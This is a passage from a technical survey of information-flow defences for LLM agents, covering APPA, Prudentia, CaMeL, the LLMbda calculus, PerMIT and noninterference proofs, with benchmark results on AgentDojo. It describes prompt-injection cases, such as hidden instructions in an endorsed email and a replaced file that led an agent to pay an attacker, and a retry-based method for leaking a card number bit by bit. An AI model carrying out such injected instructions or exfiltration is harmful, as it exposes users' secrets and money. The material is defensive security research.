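The opposite happened in a banking task that asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. To decide this properly, the agent had to read the untrusted subject lines, and the rules would then have blocked the change. Instead, the model flagged a transaction as suspicious based only on its large amount, so its context stayed trusted and the password change went through. Neither run broke a rule, but whether the user's task succeeded depended on which fields the model chose to read.

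### Recovering from a blocked call

When APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, blocks a call, it tells the agent what could make the call acceptable. Before a call runs, APPA works out the label the call would produce and checks the rules against that label. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one step, because checking the existing label would let the email go out. When the tool returns, APPA checks the actual result before adding it to the context.

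If a call fails because of its label, reading more data can't help, since labels only tighten. APPA searches a list of remedies that the developer has registered:

- **Approval.** A person, a fixed rule or another model can approve that exact call once, within limits set in advance.
- **Transformation.** Trusted code can produce a cleaned version of the data. In the payment example, this could be a function that removes the card number and security code.
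- **Missing label.** If a tool's output has no label, APPA treats it as unknown and asks registered code to assign one when a rule needs it. If this fails, the call stays blocked.

Calls can also fail because an earlier step, such as a manager's review, is missing. The agent can then complete that step and try again.

The agent can avoid tightening its main context by reading risky data in a temporary copy of itself. The copy may return only values in a fixed format, such as a number within a range or an option from a list, and APPA then discards the copy's context. An attacker can still make the copy return a false value that fits the format, and discarding the context does not undo any emails the copy has sent.

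Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on 24 attack tasks and 20 longer office tasks, in 1,320 runs. No attacks succeeded. APPA completed 87 to 91% of the office tasks and 64 to 77% of the other 24. If the runs were independent, the attack success rate could still be as high as 0.23%. But the runs repeat only 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent runs would be.

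Two versions of FIDES completed only 36 to 46% of the office tasks and let through about 30% of the attacks. This comparison is not a fair test of the design, because the rules the team wrote for FIDES left out some task requirements, such as the exact recipient. Removing parts of APPA provides stronger evidence. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full version of APPA completed 88% of the office tasks, compared with 56.5% without temporary copies and 35% without suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded against any of these versions, so the recovery features made the agent more useful but not more secure.

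Having a model give the approvals reintroduces randomness, because it might approve the same call on one run but not on the next. The limits on what the model may approve still apply.

### Asking people less often

When a call breaks a rule, a system can ask a person to approve it. People who get many such requests tend to approve them without reading them carefully. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent needs approval. Their first measure is the total number of approvals across all the tasks that the agent completes. The second is

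TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals / all tasks

TCR@0 is thus the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anyone.

The agent Prudentia adds three things to FIDES. It tells the model the labels and rules, so that the model can plan around them. It asks the model to write a plan before revealing hidden data. It also lets the model ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each later call. For example, if a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

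These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, a 2025 model, averaged over five repetitions:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with any number | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| Basic with labels, asks only if a rule fails | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 7 |

The basic agent's total number of interruptions varied considerably across repetitions of the same tasks, with a standard deviation of 14. Labels reduced the number of approvals compared with asking before every consequential call, as many commercial agents do. They increased it only compared with an agent that never asks.

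Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it needed 24 approvals where FIDES needed 8, and it completed fewer tasks without help. It also cost about four to ten times as much per task as the basic agent with labels. The experiment had no human participants. The team assumed that a user would approve every call in a successful run, so the results don't show whether real users would notice a bad request. Endorsement also makes each decision more consequential, because if the user endorses an email with a hidden instruction, later calls that follow the instruction can run without approval.

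### What the rules let through

A rule can't prevent a permitted flow that the user didn't want. The auditor may read the date and amount of any payment, so the assistant could send last year's payments as well, or send the same email fifty times, without breaking the rule. It could also write the wrong amount. Kolluri and colleagues likewise argue that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check for mistakes such as misreading a request or inventing facts.

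Developers can write narrower rules for some of these cases. For example, APPA can limit an action to one successful use, which would stop the repeated emails. But the developer has to anticipate each case, and a strict rule may block a run the user would have been happy with.

The rules also depend on correct labels. If a customer types a card number into the payment description, and the developer has labelled descriptions as readable by the auditor, the check will let the number through every time. Some labels are guesses. For example, Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using digital signatures as evidence for some labels, such as marking documentation as trusted if its maintainer has signed it. A signature would help identify who wrote the text,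 but it wouldn't reveal whether the text contained a card number.

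## What a proof of no leakage means for a random system

Label checks can keep the card number out of an email, but someone who watches the payment assistant may still learn about a payment from what it does. Noninterference, a stronger guarantee, means that secret data has no effect on anything a given observer can see. Researchers have proved versions of it for agents, but they first had to define "no effect" for systems in which the same input can produce different outputs.

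### Comparing sets of runs

The definition goes back to Goguen and Meseguer in 1982, according to *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025). For a repeatable program with public input *p* and secret *s*, it requires

*f*(*p*, *s*) = *f*(*p*, *s*′) for every *p*, *s* and *s*′

where *f* returns only what the observer sees. For someone who reads the chat channel, *p* could be the user's request and *s* the amount of the payment.

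Confidentiality depends on what else could have happened, so an analyst has to compare each run with all the others. Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, contrasts confidentiality with safety properties, such as never deleting a file, which an analyst can check by examining each possible run separately.

With a random agent, comparing single runs also gives the wrong answer. Two runs with the same amount can differ by chance, so a rule that all runs must match would reject even an agent that never reads the payment record. There are two ways to repair the definition:

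- **Possibilistic noninterference** requires the same set of possible outputs for every secret.
- **Probabilistic noninterference** requires every output *o* to have the same probability for every secret: *P*(*o* | *p*, *s*) = *P*(*o* | *p*, *s*′).

Suppose the assistant posts to the chat channel in 50% of runs when the payment amount is ordinary and in 90% when it is large. It passes the possibilistic test because it might or might not post in either case. But if ordinary and large payments are equally common, an observer who guesses "large" after a post and "ordinary" otherwise is right ½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70% of the time.

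If the observer sees ten independent runs on the same payment, the best rule is to guess "large" if there are eight or more posts. This rule is right about 94% of the time. The assistant fails the probabilistic test, which is the correct result.

The possibilistic test is especially weak for language models. At a positive temperature, with no top-p or other sampling limit, every token has some probability. Any text is then possible from any context, so an assistant would pass even if it posted the card number in 99% of runs.

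### When someone settles the free choices

A second weakness of possibilistic noninterference, called the refinement paradox, is that a program can follow a secure specification exactly and still leak. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Jacob with showing this in 1989. The leak is possible because designers often leave choices open in a specification, such as which of two waiting tasks runs first, and the finished program settles them.

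*Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) gives a small example with one secret bit and one public bit. The specification leaves the secret bit alone and lets the public bit end up as either 0 or 1:

| Secret bit | Public bit before | Public bit after, by the specification | Public bit after, in one permitted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
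| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The specification passes the possibilistic test because the final public bit can be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. The program in the last column does only what the specification permits, yet it copies the secret into the public bit. Safety properties generally don't have this problem, as *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) points out. For example, if the specification permits no run that deletes a file, a program that does only what the specification permits can't delete one.

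Changing an agent's temperature can cause the same problem. In the example from the section on testing for influence, the assistant posts in 70% of runs with a large payment and 40% with an ordinary one. Suppose it makes this choice in a single draw between two tools. An observer of one run can then guess correctly 65% of the time whether the payment was large or ordinary. Greedy decoding would always pick the more likely tool, so the assistant would post for every large payment and no ordinary one, and a single run would reveal which kind it was. Removing the randomness therefore makes this leak worse, although it also makes the agent easier to investigate.

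One remedy is to put probabilities in the specification. In an example from *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012), a program that copies the secret no longer satisfies the specification once it requires a fair coin to set the public value. Other researchers restrict which programs count as valid implementations. *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (2010) accepts only programs that let an attacker deduce no more than the specification does, and *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) requires programs to preserve the conditions that imply noninterference.

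A language model's probabilities would be hard to write into a specification because they differ for every context and change with every new version. A proof about an agent is therefore more useful if it holds whatever those probabilities are.

### Leaks through not finishing

Most practical tools for tracking data ignore what a program leaks through whether it finishes or how far it gets. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022) describes a program that stops only if a secret number is zero or less. Anyone who sees it stop learns that the number is zero or less, but the usual test, termination-insensitive noninterference, permits the program. This test is easier to apply than one that accounts for termination, and it also permits harmless programs whose loops depend on a secret.

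The usual defence is that such leaks are slow. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) gives the example of a program that counts from 0 up to a secret number and stops. The observer learns the number only when the count ends, which could take 10¹⁶ outputs for a 16-digit card number. A program that counts down from the secret reveals it in its first output and fails the test.

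In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, Bay and Askarov (2020) note that ignoring these leaks is reasonable only if the code isn't designed to exploit them. That assumption is doubtful for an agent that runs model-written code, since the model may have read an attacker's instructions before writing it.

### The LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves termination-insensitive noninterference for random agents, whereas the proof for FIDES assumes a deterministic model. The paper's small programming language, LLMbda, has commands to send text to a model, receive a reply, clear the conversation and work in a temporary copy of it.

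As in FIDES, the conversation and each reply have the combined label of everything sent to the model. If a reply is code, it runs under that label too, so the proof covers programs the model writes during the run.

LLMbda also tracks implicit flows. Suppose a program adds a message to a public conversation only if a secret is true. LLMbda stops the run when the program tries to add the message. If it changed the conversation's label instead, the conversation would still be public in runs where the secret was false, and the missing message would reveal the secret.

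To define the guarantee, let μ(*o*) be the probability that a run finishes with visible outcome *o* for one secret, and ν(*o*) the same for another. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or fail a check. The definition requires a third set of probabilities, ω, such that

μ(*o*) ≤ ω(*o*) and ν(*o*) ≤ ω(*o*) for every *o*, and Σ ω(*o*) ≤ 1

In other words, it must be possible to make the two sets of probabilities equal just by letting some of the unfinished runs finish. To check this, take the larger of μ(*o*) and ν(*o*) for each outcome and add them up. The total must not exceed 1. Here is an invented example:

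| | Posts | Emails | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 37% | 61% | 2% |
| Large amount | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Larger of the two | 39% | 61% | |

The larger values add up to exactly 100%, so this assistant just passes. The assistant that posted in 50% or 90% of runs fails because its larger values, 90% for posting and 50% for not posting, add up to 140%.

Garby and colleagues first tried comparing the probabilities among finished runs only, which turned out to be the wrong definition. This program shows the difficulty:

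```
if random() < 0.5:
    loop forever unless the amount is large
    post_message("payments", "done")
else:
    loop forever if the amount is large
    send_email("auditor@example.com", "done")
```

Each branch leaks only by failing to finish, which a termination-insensitive test is supposed to permit. But the first definition would reject the program, because its finished runs always post if the amount is large and always email if it is ordinary. Under the final definition, the larger value for each outcome is 50%, so the program passes.

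The final definition agrees with older ones in two special cases. If the model is deterministic, the definition requires only that two runs look the same when both finish, which is the ordinary termination-insensitive rule. If the agent always finishes, ω cannot exceed μ or ν, so the probabilities in μ and ν must be equal.

In general, the leak can be no larger than the average chance of not finishing. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are those chances for the two secrets,

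½ Σ |μ(*o*) − ν(*o*)| ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

With 2% and 4%, the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 3 percentage points, and the assistant in the table reaches that limit. This is because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half their difference. The averages add up to 97%, which leaves 3% for the half-differences.

This guarantee is strong for an agent that nearly always finishes and weak for one that often gets blocked. The looping program fails to finish half the time, so the limit is 50 points, and anyone who sees its message knows whether the amount was large. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that Smith and Alpízar had already proposed essentially the same definition in 2011 for programs with coin tosses, and derived these three results.

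The proof that LLMbda satisfies the definition constructs ω from an altered version of LLMbda, which skips any computation as soon as its label becomes secret and returns an empty value instead. This version can't depend on the secret, and it reaches each visible outcome at least as often as the original does. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω for every secret.

### Random draws as an input

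Garby and colleagues run LLMbda programs with a deterministic interpreter and supply the randomness from outside. We can think of this randomness as a book, written before the run, that lists a reply for every possible conversation at the first model call, the second call and so on. With a given book, the agent always does the same thing. The agent becomes random when each entry is drawn independently using the model's probabilities.

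In their example, a program asks a model twice to toss a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, then returns the number of heads. If the program reads "heads" in the first entry of a book and "tails" in the second, it returns 1. Across all books, it returns 0 with probability 0.49, 1 with probability 0.42 and 2 with probability 0.09, the same probabilities as if it had drawn each reply when needed.

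The team proved that the two views always give the same probabilities and checked all their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, so the theorems apply to the program that runs. In a real run, the interpreter fetches each reply over the network instead of reading it from a book. The equivalence assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation and a fresh random draw, which would not hold if a provider switched models during a run.

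### Two gaps in CaMeL

The team found two gaps in the label tracking of CaMeL, which has a model write a program before the agent reads untrusted data. The first, a problem known since the 1970s, is in branches the program doesn't take. The Dennings' miniature program has the same structure. It sets y to 1, then changes y to 0 if x is 0. Suppose x is secret and the tracker labels y as secret only when the second assignment runs. If x is 1, that assignment never runs, and y remains public although it reveals x. A later check on y could then let an email through.

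The second gap is outside the tracked interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL uses an ordinary Python loop to ask the model for another one. The program may have failed because a check blocked it, and the check's result can depend on a secret, but the next attempt starts without labels. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes on, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough to prevent a leak.

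A single blocked attempt reveals at most one bit, which most tracking systems tolerate because such leaks are slow. That reason no longer holds with retries, because each new program can test a different yes-or-no condition on the secret. Ten results are enough to identify a three-digit security code, since 2¹⁰ is more than 1,000, and 54 are enough for any 16-digit card number.

Randomness would slow this attack but not stop it. If each answer were as noisy as the posts in the 50% and 90% example, asking each of the ten questions ten times would recover all ten bits about half the time.

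Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, first tests its programs on made-up data. It can revise its program after each error because the errors can't depend on real secrets, and it uses the real data only after it has a working program. This also avoids repeating real actions, such as payments, after a failure. But a user or scheduler that restarts a failed agent creates another loop outside the tracked part of the system, and a theorem about one run doesn't limit what leaks over many runs.

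### Results on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each with nine attacks, and repeated every test three times. These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 65% |
| Randori, without relabelling | Not tested | 54% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

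With so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 19 to 27 percentage points in each direction. Part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with checks comes from looser rules. Randori applies only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may relabel untrusted data as trusted, for example when the user asks it to pay a bill described in a file. The planner decides this before the agent reads the file. A second theorem states that relabelling data as trusted can't expose secrets, whatever untrusted data an attacker chooses.

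Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both replaced the contents of a file that the user had asked the agent to read and act on, and the agent paid the attacker. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed tools that the agent's program would never call. Fixing the program in advance was enough to stop these attacks, so they provide little evidence about how well the labels work.

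### Proofs for any strategy and any random draws

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for protecting an agent's stored notes. Its theorems hold for any strategy the agent uses to choose its actions based on what it has seen and on random draws.

In PerMIT, the agent can't read tool results or untrusted notes directly. It gets an opaque name for each one, and a person or another model has to approve the exact text before the agent can read it or a tool can receive it. If the payment assistant tried to email the whole record, the approver would see the card number first.

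One theorem compares two runs with the same user input, the same timetable of events and the same random draws, but different untrusted data. If the approval screens show the same content and receive the same decisions in both runs, the agent must take the same actions. Untrusted text can therefore influence the agent only through what the approver sees. The theorem holds for each sequence of random draws separately, so it doesn't require knowing how likely any sequence is.

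Fixing the random draws is a stricter test than comparing probabilities. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and posts "yes" if the result matches a secret bit and "no" otherwise. It posts "yes" half the time for either value of the bit, so an observer who can't see the coin learns nothing about the bit, and the agent passes the probabilistic test. But if two runs use the same coin result and different bits, the messages differ, so the agent fails the fixed-draw test. Encryption with a random key passes the probabilistic test and fails the fixed-draw test for the same reason.

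PerMIT's second theorem applies to each run separately. Any value that reaches a sensitive tool must be something the user typed or the approver accepted for that exact tool. However, an approval can be reused later in a different task, and the agent can combine two separately approved values. In the basic version, the agent can also put an approved value into a call to a read-only tool, such as a web search. The single-user theorems have proofs checked in Lean, but the results about sharing notes between users have only written proofs.

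### What the proofs assume

- **Correct labels.** If a developer labels payment descriptions as public and a customer types a card number into one, LLMbda's theorem permits the agent to publish it. PerMIT avoids some of this risk by treating every tool result as untrusted, including error messages, but it relies on the approver to make sound decisions.
- **Honest tools.** In the Randori tests, all the tools were simulations written in LLMbda. Garby and colleagues describe the lack of a general model of outside tools and data as a limitation. A real tool could receive only permitted data and still send out a credentials file, like the weather tool in the first section.
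- **No timing channels.** PerMIT's theorems exclude timing, and LLMbda's definition compares final outcomes without recording how long they took. If a model writes a longer plan for large payments, the auditor's email arrives later, which could reveal something about the amount. Hillston, Piazza and Rossi (2018), in *Persistent Stochastic Non-Interference*, cover this kind of leak by giving each action a random duration and requiring the rates of visible actions not to depend on secret activity. An agent would find that hard to satisfy, because a model takes longer to write a longer reply.
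- **A faithful implementation.** Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that a deployed system matches them. LLMbda narrows this gap by running the same interpreter that the theorems describe, although the code that contacts the model over the network is outside the proof. Jiang and colleagues give no proof that a deployed version of PerMIT follows their formal model.
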